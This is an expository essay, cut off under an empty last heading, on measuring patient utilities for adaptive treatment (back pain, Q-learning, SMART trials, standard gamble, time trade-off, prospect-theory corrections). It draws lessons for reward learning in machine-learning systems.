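# Inferring patient preferences in adaptive treatment: lessons for value learning

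## Adaptive treatment, patient utilities and reward learning

Adaptive treatment is medical care that changes as the illness responds. Most care for chronic disease works this way. A doctor tries a treatment, waits, and then keeps it, adds to it or replaces it. To choose well among sequences of treatments, the doctor has to know what each treatment does and how much the patient cares about each effect. Clinical researchers have spent half a century asking patients what they care about, checking the answers and running trials of decisions based on them. Engineers who train machine-learning systems on human judgments now face a similar problem in reward learning, also called value learning, where a system has to work out from people's answers what it should aim for.

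The usual American definition of chronic low back pain, given in *The Back Pain Consortium (BACPAC) Research Program* (Mauck, Lotz and colleagues, 2023), is pain that has lasted at least three months and was present on at least half the days of the past six months. A patient with this condition has to choose a first treatment. Her options might be the four compared in BEST, a recent American trial: a self-care programme, acceptance and commitment therapy (a talking therapy), the drug duloxetine, and exercise with manual therapy. Twelve weeks later she has to decide whether to keep that treatment, add another or switch. Nobody can tell her with much confidence what will work because, as Mauck and colleagues write, some patients respond well to any given treatment, others do not respond at all, and researchers have little idea which patients will respond.

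Even perfect forecasts would not settle her choice. Suppose duloxetine would relieve most of the pain but leave her drowsy and no more active than before, while exercise would leave some of the pain but get her walking and lifting again. Which is better depends on what she values. Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, argue that patients in this same group who put physical function before pain should, in principle, get a different sequence of treatments from those with the opposite priorities. Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, give an example from epilepsy, where drugs that control seizures well enough for a patient to drive can also dull the mind. A student in a city might give up driving to think clearly, then want the opposite after moving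 to the suburbs, even though the drugs' effects have not changed.

### Regimes and expected utility

A dynamic treatment regime is a sequence of rules, one for each decision point. Each rule takes the patient's history so far and returns the next treatment. A simple example is "Start with exercise; if that has not helped after twelve weeks, add a talking therapy." Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, define the optimal regime as the one that would give the best average outcome if the whole population followed it. If Y*(d) is the outcome a person would have under regime d, the optimal regime is the d that maximizes the expected value E[Y*(d)].

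Y here is a single number, and investigators normally fix its formula in advance. In BEST, the number came from three ratings on a scale of 0 to 10: how bad the pain is, how much it interferes with enjoying life, and how much it interferes with general activity (Sperger, Kidwell and colleagues, 2025, *Statistical Design and Rationale of the Biomarkers for Evaluating Spine Treatments (BEST)*). The formula is the same for every patient, whatever her priorities.

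To account for the patient's priorities, one can replace Y with her utility. Utility measures how good an outcome is to a person, on a scale where being dead is 0 and full health is 1. Researchers measure it with interview methods such as the standard gamble and the time trade-off. Since no treatment has a certain result, a regime offers her an expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

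When an outcome has several parts, many statisticians take the shortcut of giving each part a preference weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and scoring the outcome by the weighted sum. Zitovsky and colleagues and Zhong and Wang both do this and call the result a utility, though it usually has no anchor at death. The weighted sum also assumes that an extra bit of mobility is worth the same to a patient in severe pain as in mild pain, an assumption she might well reject.

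### Solving the last decision first

The standard method for finding the best regime is backward induction. One solves the last decision first, for every situation the patient might be in by then, and next the decision before it. A small example with invented numbers shows why the order matters.

Two patients each choose between starting with duloxetine and starting with exercise. Duloxetine helps 60% of people, who end up comfortable but drowsy and inactive. Exercise helps 50%, who end up active with some pain. People who improve stay on their first treatment, while the rest are no better off at week twelve and have to choose again. If duloxetine fails, switching to exercise gives a 50% chance of the active result, and adding a talking therapy to the drug gives a 40% chance of the comfortable one. If exercise fails, switching to duloxetine gives a 60% chance of the comfortable result, and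 adding the talking therapy to exercise gives a 40% chance of the active one. If the second plan also fails, the patient stays as she was.

The patient who cares most about pain gives the comfortable state a utility of 0.80, the active state 0.70 and no improvement 0.50. The patient who cares most about function gives them 0.65, 0.85 and 0.50.

| Decision | Pain-first patient | Function-first patient |
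|---|---|---|
| Duloxetine failed: switch to exercise | 0.600 | 0.675 |
| Duloxetine failed: add talking therapy | 0.620 | 0.560 |
| Exercise failed: switch to duloxetine | 0.680 | 0.590 |
| Exercise failed: add talking therapy | 0.580 | 0.640 |
| Start with duloxetine, then choose best | 0.728 | 0.660 |
| Start with exercise, then choose best | 0.690 | 0.745 |

The top four rows are the week-twelve decisions. If duloxetine has failed the pain-first patient, her best option is to add the talking therapy, which has an expected utility of 0.620. We can then use 0.620 as the value of a failed course of duloxetine when evaluating the first decision. Starting with duloxetine gives her a 60% chance of 0.80 and a 40% chance of 0.620, for an expected utility of 0.728. This is her best first treatment, while the function-first patient should start with exercise. The best choice differs between the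 two patients at every decision in the table, though the treatments work equally well for both. Putting the function-first patient on the pain-first patient's plan would give her an expected utility of 0.614 instead of 0.745.

If a course of exercise, even a failed one, left people fit enough that duloxetine then helped 90% of them, and the other numbers stayed the same, the pain-first patient's value for starting with exercise would rise to 0.735, and she too should start there. At week twelve, duloxetine would still look like the better first treatment for her, since it helps more people and gets them to the state she prefers. Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021) mention a more extreme case in their lecture slides, where the best treatment does harm at first but prepares the patient to respond better later.

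With real data, statisticians estimate the entries of such a table by regression, a method they call Q-learning. The Q-function at the last stage is the expected outcome of giving treatment a to a patient with history h. The regression for the stage before then predicts the largest value of this function over the available treatments. Wang and Tom point out that taking a maximum at each step makes the earlier Q-functions nonlinear, so a linear model fits them poorly even if it was exactly right for the last stage. Errors in the patient's utilities also spread backwards, from the final outcomes to every decision before them.

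### Trials that randomize more than once

An ordinary trial cannot provide all the percentages in the example because it randomizes patients only once. It can show how many people benefit from exercise, but not how to treat the rest. According to *A case study of SMART attributes*, trials of a single decision cannot detect delayed effects or interactions between successive treatments.

A sequential, multiple assignment, randomized trial, or SMART, randomizes patients again at later stages, often depending on how they responded to earlier treatment. *Incorporating Participants' Welfare into Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (Wang, Deliu and colleagues, 2022) describes one in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The investigators randomized the children to mild behavioural therapy or a low dose of medication. From eight weeks on, they checked each child's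 response. If a child had not improved enough, they randomized that child again, to either more of the same treatment or both treatments together. The two starting treatments and two follow-up options give four regimes. Such trials are still fairly rare. *A review of use of external data and update on reporting standards* covers 80 of them, published between 1992 and 2024, of which only 35 had been completed.

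*The OPTIMIZE study* is the protocol for a recent trial in chronic low back pain. Patients were randomized to start with physical therapy or cognitive behavioural therapy, and those whose pain-related disability had not fallen by half after about ten weeks were randomized again, to the other treatment or to a mindfulness programme. Julie Fritz and colleagues randomized 749 adults at the first stage and 423 at the second. Those who started with physical therapy gained more function, according to HealthDay's *Physical therapy may be beneficial for chronic low back pain* (2026). The gains were small, though, and the clinical advice in epocrates' *Physical therapy offers modest edge in chronic low back pain care* (2026) is that switching or adding therapies may not improve long-term outcomes.

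These are averages, which can hide patients who should have received different treatments. But the result does limit how much preferences could matter. If two second treatments would lead to much the same pain, function and side effects for a patient, her utilities give little reason to prefer either one.

### Outcomes, treatments, answers and choices

The word "preference" has several meanings in this literature, and confusing them leads to the wrong objective. An outcome preference is how a person weighs results, such as strong pain relief against the risk of addiction when a surgeon offers opioids. A treatment preference is a liking for one treatment over another, and it depends partly on what the person believes about the treatments. One patient may refuse duloxetine because she hates feeling drowsy, while another may refuse it because she wrongly thinks it is an opioid. Better information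 would change only the second patient's mind, but both would give the same answer on a form about which treatment they want.

Treatment preferences still matter for running a trial, since people who dislike their assigned treatment may drop out or never enrol. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a SMART in which a patient's stated preference affects which treatment she is likely to get at the second randomization. They define her "utility" as the probability that she gets the treatment she prefers. This is a reasonable goal for trial participants, but it differs from the utility of a health outcome, because a patient could be certain to get her preferred treatment and still end up in a state she dislikes.

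Asking patients directly about outcomes does not guarantee useful answers either. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* surveyed about 800 family-practice patients on end-of-life care. The median importance rating was 10 out of 10 both for living as long as possible and for being comfortable and suffering as little as possible. Ratings of some values were barely associated with the treatments one would expect patients with those values to prefer. The researchers interpret this as patients not recognizing the trade-offs. The rating scale is probably partly responsible, because it lets patients give two conflicting aims full marks. Learning how patients weigh different aims requires asking what they would give up for each.

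Researchers also distinguish stated preferences, which are answers to questions, from revealed preferences, which are choices people actually make. *Scaling up health interventions in resource-poor countries* traces the idea of revealed preference to the economist Paul Samuelson. Actual choices have consequences for the chooser, which is a good reason to take them seriously. In health care, however, regulators and insurers decide what is on offer, so choices can only reveal preferences among treatments that patients can already get, as *Stated patient preferences for overnight at-home diagnostic assessment of sleep disorders* notes. As before, people are also choosing a treatment, so their choice reflects their beliefs as well as their preferences.

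Researchers disagree about whether people's survey answers predict their choices. The sleep researchers say that discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people pick between described options, have high external validity. Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues (2015), in *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences*, thought there was still little evidence of this. They set out to compare parents' survey answers with their actual decisions on vaccinating a newborn against hepatitis B.

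### Reward learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns which actions earn the highest score, as defined by its reward function. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. A programmer can write down the reward for winning at chess, but nobody knows how to write one down for giving a helpful answer, so developers estimate it from people's comparisons, ratings or behaviour and then have the system optimize the estimate. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward from the decisions of someone presumed to be pursuing it already.

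Getting from answers to a reward takes a response model, an assumption about how people's true preferences produce what they say or do. For comparisons between two options the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two options, the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

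If both options have equal rewards, the person picks A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, she picks it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. The developer collects many comparisons and looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

Only the difference between the two rewards matters in this formula. Adding 5 to every reward changes no prediction, so comparisons alone cannot determine where zero is, whereas the clinical utility scale sets death at zero. The model also treats mistakes as random, and as more frequent when the options have similar rewards. If the wording of a question biases everyone's answers in the same direction, the fitted rewards will include that bias, and more data will not remove it.

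Health researchers analyse discrete choice experiments with formulas closely related to this one, and the two fields share some vocabulary. Kosorok and colleagues list "treatment policy" among the names for a dynamic treatment regime and note that "action" often replaces "treatment". The patient's utilities correspond to the reward function, the questionnaire to the feedback, and the treatment regime to the policy.

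Zitovsky and colleagues think that preference-based reinforcement learning, a popular kind of reward learning, does not fit clinical trials. In this method, people rank whole courses of behaviour, and the system learns one reward function for the population. This has worked in games and robotics, where new courses of behaviour are easy to generate. But a patient lives through only one course of treatment, so she has no second one to rank it against, and a reward function for the population does not capture her individual preferences. Clinical researchers get around the first difficulty by asking the patient to compare descriptions of treatment courses she has not lived through, though she may misjudge what they would be like.

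The number of available actions also matters. A back-pain regime chooses from a handful of treatments that earlier trials found to work, so a mistaken utility will usually just lead to a worse treatment from that set. A system that searches a vast range of actions can find some that score high on the estimated reward but are terrible by the true one, and good results in the clinic would not rule this out.

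Medicine is still informative because it has the features that make reward learning hard. A wrong estimate of a patient's preferences can lead to treatment that takes away her independence or shortens her life, and no one can rerun her illness with different weights to see whether she would have been better off. Clinical researchers have instead checked their estimates by asking the same people the same question in different forms, and by randomizing patients to decisions based on their own stated utilities and following their outcomes.

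## The standard gamble and the time trade-off

The back-pain example used invented utilities. To get real ones, an interviewer asks the patient what she would give up to be rid of a health state. The standard gamble measures the risk of death she would accept, while the time trade-off measures how many years of life she would give up.

Both interviews start with a health state. Patients can value their own current health, but researchers often want values for states the respondent has never been in, which they must describe. Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025), in *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, valued the seizures that brain tumours cause. They drafted short descriptions from the medical literature and revised them with patients and clinicians. The wording matters a good deal. Their 302 British respondents gave a mean utility of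 0.607 to a single day with a mild seizure, but only 0.504 to ten years with one such seizure a year. The ten-year description also covered wider effects such as worry and social isolation, and respondents were probably reacting to those more than to the seizure.

### The gamble, step by step

Suppose the pain-first patient is valuing the active state, in which she can walk and lift again but has some pain. The interviewer asks her to imagine living in this state for ten years and then dying. He then offers her an imaginary treatment that will either give her the same ten years in full health or kill her painlessly within a week.

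The interviewer first offers the patient a 100% chance of full health. She should accept, and if she does not, she has probably misunderstood. The interviewer then offers a 0% chance, which she refuses. She accepts at 90%, refuses at 10%, accepts at 80% and refuses at 20%. At 70% she cannot choose, and the interviewer records a utility of 0.70.

Researchers call this back-and-forth order "ping-pong". The alternative is titration, which lowers the chance of full health one step at a time until the respondent changes her answer. Because most people find probabilities hard to picture, interviewers often show them as drawings. In *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health*, the computer showed a grid of 100 faces and blacked out one for each percentage point of the treatment's risk of death. Robinson and colleagues, who worked online without interviewers, put all eleven gambles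 in one table and had people choose row by row.

### Why the indifference point is a utility

The justification comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk, whose axioms Torrance, in *Toward a utility theory foundation for health status index models*, restated for health outcomes. In a standard modern version there are four:

- Completeness: she can compare any two options, and either prefers one or is indifferent.
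- Transitivity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: if she ranks full health above the active state and the active state above death, some gamble between full health and death is exactly as good to her as the active state.
- Independence: if she is indifferent between X and Y, replacing X with Y inside a larger gamble makes no difference to her.

Someone who satisfies all four chooses as if she were maximizing the expected value of a utility function u. Shifting or stretching u changes none of her choices, so we are free to set u(full health) = 1 and u(death) = 0. Continuity guarantees that the interviewer has an indifference point to find. If p is the chance of full health at that point, then

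u(state) = p × u(full health) + (1 − p) × u(death) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Independence lets us use the number in other decisions. Suppose an operation has a 60% chance of putting her in the active state and a 40% chance of killing her. To her, the active state is as good as a 70% chance of full health, so we can substitute one for the other. The operation is then as good as a 0.60 × 0.70 = 42% chance of full health, and its expected utility is 0.42. The expected utilities in the back-pain table relied on the same substitution.

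The interview relies on assumptions that are not in the axioms. The patient has to imagine the state accurately, accept that it will stay the same for ten years, and treat a 30% risk of death as a 30% risk. The 0.70 is also specific to ten years, because the axioms don't imply that she would give the same answer for thirty.

### The trade-off, step by step

George Torrance and colleagues developed the time trade-off specifically for health care. It involves no probabilities. In *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013) tested a script in which the respondent chooses between two lives. Life A is a period in full health, whose length the interviewer varies, followed by death. Life B is ten years with the health problems, followed by death.

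Our patient first chooses between ten healthy years and ten years in the active state, and takes the healthy years. She prefers ten years in the active state to immediate death, so she considers the state better than death. Offered fewer healthy years in place of the ten in the active state, she turns down five, accepts eight, turns down six and accepts seven. The interviewer takes the midpoint between six and seven and records 6.5 / 10 = 0.65. The standard gamble usually gives a higher value.

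The formula comes from the linear QALY model, in which the value of t years in a state is u(state) × t. At the indifference point both lives have the same value, so u(state) × 10 = 1 × 6.5.

That equation rests on several assumptions. One is constant proportional trade-off, meaning that a patient who would give up 3.5 years out of 10 would also give up 14 out of 40. Another is that every year counts the same, however far off it is. If our patient discounts future years at 5% a year, her answer implies a utility of about 0.70, which the standard formula understates. The model also assigns no value to anything after her death, so it cannot represent a mother who refuses to trade because she wants to see her daughter grow up.

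Since the question involves no risk, using the 0.65 in an expected-utility calculation also assumes that she is neutral about gambles on length of life. She would then be indifferent between five healthy years for certain and a coin toss between ten healthy years and immediate death, but many people would take the five years. Some writers therefore reserve the word "utility" for answers to the gamble and call other answers "values", as in *Health economics and health preference concepts to orthopedics practitioners*.

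Answers are affected by details of the interview that should not matter under the linear model. Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues report in *Time trade-off* (2013) that titration gives values 0.10 to 0.15 higher than ping-pong, and that a higher starting offer raises answers. Values are usually much lower if the interviewer fixes the healthy years and varies the years in poor health.

The task is also hard. Of the 121 people Janssen and colleagues interviewed in Rotterdam, 98% thought the instructions were clear, but 60% had difficulty deciding where the two lives became equal. They took a median of 68 seconds and seven steps per health state. In an earlier internet study with a different version of the task, people took 17 seconds and four steps, and many rated even mild states as no better than being dead.

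### States worse than death, and states that pass

Some people would rather die than live in certain health states. In *Health state utilities associated with X-linked retinitis pigmentosa (XLRP)*, 16.3% of participants gave blindness a negative utility. The ordinary time trade-off cannot measure a utility below zero, because respondents cannot give up more than all ten healthy years.

An older solution compared immediate death with x healthy years followed by 10 − x years in the bad state. At indifference, 0 = x + (10 − x) × u, so u = −x / (10 − x). This can produce very large negative numbers. A respondent who would need 9.75 healthy years to accept three months in the bad state gives it a utility of −39. If nine other people say 0.50, the average for the ten is −3.45. Researchers rescaled negative answers so that none fell below −1, using rules that Janssen and colleagues call arbitrary.

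The composite time trade-off instead makes Life B ten healthy years followed by ten in the state, and Life A anything up to ten healthy years. If a respondent is indifferent when Life A is six healthy years, then 6 = 10 + 10 × u, so u = −0.40. This also assumes additive independence, meaning that ten years in the state are just as bad after ten healthy years as they would be starting today. The scale still stops at −1, since nobody can give up more than the ten healthy years. One woman in *The use of composite time trade-off and discrete choice experiment methods* gave up all ten when valuing each of four states and still had not reached indifference.

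These negative values affect public decisions. Since 27 August 2026, NICE, which judges whether treatments are worth their cost to the health service in England, has used a new set of utilities for the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire with five questions about health. The set comes from composite trade-offs with 1,200 British adults and gives the worst possible state a value of −0.567, compared with −0.285 in an earlier set for England (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026, *EQ-5D population norms for England*). When Cheng and colleagues scored the same survey answers with both sets, people who called their health very bad averaged 0.243 on the new set and 0.313 on the old one. The sets also differ in their samples and statistical models, so the interview method may not be the cause of these differences.

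Temporary states cause trouble of another sort. Hardly anyone would risk death to avoid one bad day, so an ordinary gamble would put a mild seizure and a severe one both very close to 1. Robinson and colleagues used a chained gamble, which replaces death with a state that is bad but better than death, called the anchor. The respondent chooses between a day with the seizure and a gamble between a day in full health and a day in the anchor state. A separate gamble against death gives the utility of the anchor. If she is indifferent at a probability q of full health, then

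u(seizure) = q × 1 + (1 − q) × u(anchor)

With q = 0.40 and an anchor at 0.30, the seizure's utility is 0.58. Any error in the anchor's utility carries over to the seizure's. Respondents gave this anchor state a mean of 0.318, while its official British value at the time was 0.100. With an anchor of 0.10, the same answer about the seizure would give 0.46. Unlike a single gamble, chaining also assumes that the anchor's utility is the same for both durations, because respondents valued the anchor over ten years and the seizure over one day.

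### People who will not trade

In *Construct validity of the interview Time Trade-Off and computer Time Trade-Off*, 10 of 30 patients with rheumatoid arthritis would not give up a single year for perfect health. They did not report better health than the others, but the formula gives them a utility of 1, as if they had no arthritis.

Some of these refusals may occur because the steps are too large. If the smallest offer is a whole year, a patient who would give up three months looks the same as one who would give up nothing. Other refusals may be sincere, or may be a protest against bargaining over one's life, as *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach* points out. Giving up the maximum is also common. In *What utility scores do mental health service users, healthcare professionals*, respondents gave up no time in 12% of trade-off answers and the maximum in 26%.

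Stainer, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, followed standard practice and excluded anyone who would not trade for any state. This makes sense if the refusals are protests, but if they are sincere, it removes the people who care most about staying alive, and the average utility is too low.

### How long the state lasts

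The linear model implies that utilities should not depend on the number of years in the question. Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015), in *The time horizon matters*, checked this with members of the British public, who valued mild, moderate and severe arthritis of the hip by both methods. One set of questions used ten years. The other used 20, 30, 40 or 50 years, whichever was closest to the time the person expected to live. In the first phase, 80 people answered the ten-year questions and 35 of them went on to the longer ones. In the second phase, 101 new people answered both sets in random order. Their mean utilities were:

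| Hip arthritis | Trade-off, 10 years | Trade-off, own life expectancy | Gamble, 10 years | Gamble, own life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Moderate | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Severe | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

Over both phases, the longer horizon gave a lower mean in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 0.09. Five of the differences were statistically significant. Attema and colleagues found mixed results in the wider literature, with some studies reporting the opposite, so it is more certain that the horizon has an effect than that a longer one lowers the mean.

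Differences this small can change which treatment is chosen. In the back-pain example, if duloxetine failed the pain-first patient, adding a talking therapy scored 0.620 and switching to exercise scored 0.600. If her utility for the active state were 0.75 instead of 0.70, and nothing else changed, switching would be the better choice, at 0.625.

The ten-year questions also failed to detect differences that people saw. On a simple rating scale, 97.5% of the first group put mild arthritis above moderate, but only 32.5% did so in the ten-year trade-off and 23.1% in the ten-year gamble. With the longer horizon, 54.3% did so in both methods. Most people who gave the two states equal utilities therefore had a preference that the questions were too coarse to detect. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because the first phase always put the ten-year questions first. In the second phase,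 the gain was smaller (51.5% to 62.4% in the trade-off, 34.7% to 45.5% in the gamble) and not significant. However, the test treated the two sets of answers as coming from different people, which probably made a real difference harder to detect.

### Rating scales and discrete choice experiments

A rating scale is the quickest method: the respondent marks a point on a line from death to full health, without having to give anything up. For moderate angina, *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble* (Morimoto and Fukui, 2007) cites a rating of 0.718 and a time trade-off value of 0.832. People tend to avoid the ends of the line, and their rating of a health state depends on which others they are rating. For such reasons, *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* (Wiedermann and Frick, 2014) advises using ratings only to rank health states.

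In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between options, and researchers don't look for a point of indifference. Morillon, Benkhalti and colleagues (2022), in *Preferences of patients with chronic low back pain about nonsurgical treatments*, analysed the choices of 424 patients in Quebec. Each patient saw ten pairs of hypothetical treatments, plus two pairs that checked for consistency, and could reject both treatments in a pair. The treatments varied in seven ways, including the type of treatment, the amount of pain relief, how long the relief lasted and the effect on sleep. For example, one treatment might be yoga that halves the pain, and the other an injection that removes it for two months.

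Researchers analyse the choices with a random utility model, in which a treatment's utility is the sum of its features' contributions and a random error, and the patient picks the treatment with the higher utility. With the usual kind of error, this gives the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model. In Quebec, the type of treatment carried 35% of the weight, pain relief 19% and difficulty with daily activities 12%. A doctor should be careful about using these as preference weights, because the 35% is a treatment preference and may reflect what patients believe about injections or psychotherapy. The shares also depend on the range of outcomes offered. If the best pain relief in the survey had been "slight" instead of "no pain", pain relief would probably have carried less weight.

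As *Valuing health‐related quality of life* notes, the resulting utilities are only relative, so like Bradley-Terry rewards they have no fixed zero. This doesn't affect choices between gambles over the same outcomes, but it matters when the options differ in length of life. Ten years at a utility of 0.50 are worth 5.0 QALYs and six years at 0.90 are worth 5.4, so the shorter life is better. If we add 5 to both utilities, as the choice model allows, the totals become 55 and 35.4, and the longer life is better. To fix the zero, researchers have to include death or length of life in the choices, or take values from another method.

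| Method | What the respondent does | Scale | Information about risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | Accepts or refuses a risk of death | Death 0, full health 1 | Included in the answer |
| Time trade-off | Gives up years of life | Death 0, full health 1 | None, unless she is neutral about gambles on length of life |
| Rating scale | Marks a line | An order of states | None |
| Discrete choice experiment | Picks one of two descriptions | Relative distances, no fixed zero | None, unless the options include risks |

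### Why a ranking is not enough

Suppose a patient ranks full health above her present state, and her present state above death. A surgeon offers an operation with an 85% chance of full health and a 15% chance of death. She should have the operation if her present state has a utility of 0.70, but refuse it if the utility is 0.95. Her ranking is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine whether she should have the operation.

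The standard gamble uses stated probabilities to measure how far apart outcomes are in value. Reward learning from pairwise comparisons usually has no such probabilities, because people compare outcomes that are certain, such as two finished chatbot answers. It infers the distances from how often people disagree or contradict themselves. Suppose raters choose answer A over answer B 73% of the time and B over C 95% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A is 1 unit above B and B is 3 units above C. On a scale with C at 0 and A at 1, B is at 0.75. If a system can either produce B for certain or take a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, it should produce B.

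Now suppose A's advantage over B were just as small but easier to spot, so that raters chose A 95% of the time. The model would put B at 0.50, which implies that the system should gamble, even though the raters care about the three answers exactly as much as before. The model would estimate a large difference in value between A and B only because the comparison is easy.

In the second phase of the arthritis interviews, all 101 people rated mild arthritis above moderate and moderate above severe. If they had expressed this as choices, both comparisons would have come out at 100%, and the Bradley-Terry model could not have estimated finite distances, because larger distances always fit unanimous choices better. But in the ten-year trade-off, the same people put mild and moderate 0.11 apart, and moderate and severe 0.35 apart.

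Developers could ask raters to compare gambles instead, for example B for certain against an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. The distances would no longer depend entirely on the pattern of errors. But the raters would have to handle probabilities as von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require, and according to *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health*, people systematically fail to do so.

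## Why the two methods disagree, and whether answers should be corrected

The pain-first patient valued the active state at 0.70 in the standard gamble and 0.65 in the time trade-off. Standard gamble values are usually higher, and health economists long attributed the gap to discounting, which makes time trade-off values too low but does not affect gamble values.

Several studies had found that time trade-off values matched people's preferences better than gamble values did, which would be impossible if that explanation were complete. Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities*, argued that the mistake was to assume that people's answers follow von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

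### Four distortions

Bleichrodt drew on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people actually choose under risk. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as their present situation. They give losses more weight than gains of the same size (loss aversion), and they treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller (probability weighting).

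Loss aversion raises the values from both methods. In the gamble, the patient imagines that she is already in the active state, so full health is a gain and death is a loss. If she gives the loss extra weight, she will want a better chance of full health before she accepts. In the time trade-off, she gives up years that she regards as hers, so she will want to keep more of them. The value should fall if the interviewer instead fixes the healthy years and asks how many years in the active state would be as good, because she is then giving up health. This fits the finding of Attema and colleagues that reversing the question this way usually gives much lower values.

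Probability weighting affects only the gamble. In Bleichrodt's example, a man is indifferent between a health state and a gamble with a 70% chance of full health, but he treats 70% as if it were 55%, so his utility for the state is 0.55 rather than 0.70. Below about 35%, people treat probabilities as higher than they are, but most gamble answers are well above that.

The last distortion, scale compatibility, is people's tendency to give more weight to the quantity they answer in. It is not part of prospect theory. Time trade-off answers are in years, so respondents give more weight to years and give up fewer of them. Gamble answers are probabilities, but a respondent could focus on either the chance of cure or the chance of death, which would push her answer in opposite directions.

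| Distortion | Standard gamble | Time trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Too high | Too high |
| Probability weighting | Usually too high | No effect |
| Less weight on distant years | No effect | Too low |
| Scale compatibility | Unclear | Too high |

On this account, the gamble overstates utilities, while the time trade-off could overstate or understate them, or be about right if its distortions happen to cancel. Correcting the time trade-off only for discounting might then make it less accurate, because the upward distortions would remain.

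### Correcting a gamble

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, had already proposed using prospect theory to work back from people's answers to their utilities. The correction for the gamble is easy to derive. Suppose a patient's health state has utility u, and she is indifferent when the chance of full health is p. Compared with her present state, full health is a gain of 1 − u and death is a loss of u. If losses count λ times as much as gains, indifference means that

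p × (1 − u) = λ × (1 − p) × u

and therefore

u = p / (p + λ(1 − p))

To allow for probability weighting as well, we replace each probability with the weight the patient gives it, w⁺ for gains and w⁻ for losses:

u = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p))

If λ is 1 and she takes probabilities at face value, this reduces to the usual u = p.

A patient who is indifferent at p = 0.85, with a loss aversion of 2 and no probability weighting, has a corrected utility of 0.85 / (0.85 + 2 × 0.15), or about 0.74. Suppose a surgeon offers her an operation with an 80% chance of cure and a 20% chance of death, which has an expected utility of 0.80. By her uncorrected utility of 0.85 she should refuse, and she would. By her corrected utility she should have the operation. The correction changes the advice if her loss aversion is above about 1.4.

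*Health Utility Bias* (Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin, 2008) includes a conversion table that also corrects for probability weighting, using Tversky and Kahneman's standard estimates. This fuller correction turns 0.85 into 0.573, so the surgeon should recommend the operation even if it killed 40% of patients.

Applying the same table to the back-pain example, as if those utilities had come from gambles, changes none of the decisions for either patient. None of the treatments in that example risks death, and the correction lowers the utilities of all three outcomes without much changing how they compare. The correction matters more when a choice involves death or a complete cure, as many public funding decisions do. If the utility of a condition falls from 0.85 to 0.74, curing it for ten years is worth 2.6 QALYs instead of 1.5, and ten extra years of life with it are worth 7.4 instead of 8.5.

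### Measuring the distortions in each person

Standard estimates of loss aversion may not suit a particular patient, so Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured the distortions separately in each of 99 business students in Rotterdam. The students imagined reaching 50 in perfect health and then living with a disease for their last 20 years. They valued three health states by both methods. The mildest involved slight problems with walking and usual activities, and the worst combined severe pain with moderate problems walking.

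The students also chose between medicines with uncertain effects on how long they would live. Suppose a student thinks a coin toss between five extra years and three fewer years is as good as no change. Suppose she also thinks a coin toss between five extra years and no change is worth two extra years, and one between three fewer years and no change is as bad as losing one year. For her, a gain of two years offsets a loss of one, so her loss aversion is 2. The median among the students was also 2, but they varied a lot, with half falling between 1.0 and 3.5. Over that range, the patient's answer of 0.85 could mean anything from 0.85 down to 0.62.

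Two students refused to give up any years, which left 97 for the analysis. Their mean values were:

| Health state | Trade-off, raw | Gamble, raw | Trade-off, corrected | Gamble, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.492 | 0.506 |
| Middle | 0.605 | 0.706 | 0.442 | 0.456 |
| Worst | 0.390 | 0.518 | 0.279 | 0.319 |

The raw gaps were all statistically significant, but the corrected ones were not. That result depends on how the researchers described each student's distortions. The table shows the nonparametric correction, which follows each student's answers without assuming a particular shape for the curves. When Lipman and colleagues fitted the standard formulas to each student instead, gaps of 0.09 to 0.11 remained, all significant.

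Twenty-nine of the students gave at least one health state a lower value than another state that was no better in any respect and worse in some. Excluding them did not change the main results, but it is worrying that so many made this mistake with only a few fairly mild states to compare. Bleichrodt had predicted that correcting for the curved utility of life years would raise time trade-off values, but here the correction lowered them, from 0.665 to 0.611 for the mildest state. The students mostly discounted additional years lost, just as they discounted additional years gained, and the model treats the years given up in a time trade-off as losses.

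The authors themselves warn that the corrected values are low. The official Dutch value for the mildest state is 0.876. The students' raw trade-off value was already well below this, perhaps because they were young and healthy, and correction lowered it to 0.492. At that value, ten years with slight trouble walking and doing usual activities would be worth less than five healthy years. I doubt that many people think so.

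### Whether agreement shows that either is right

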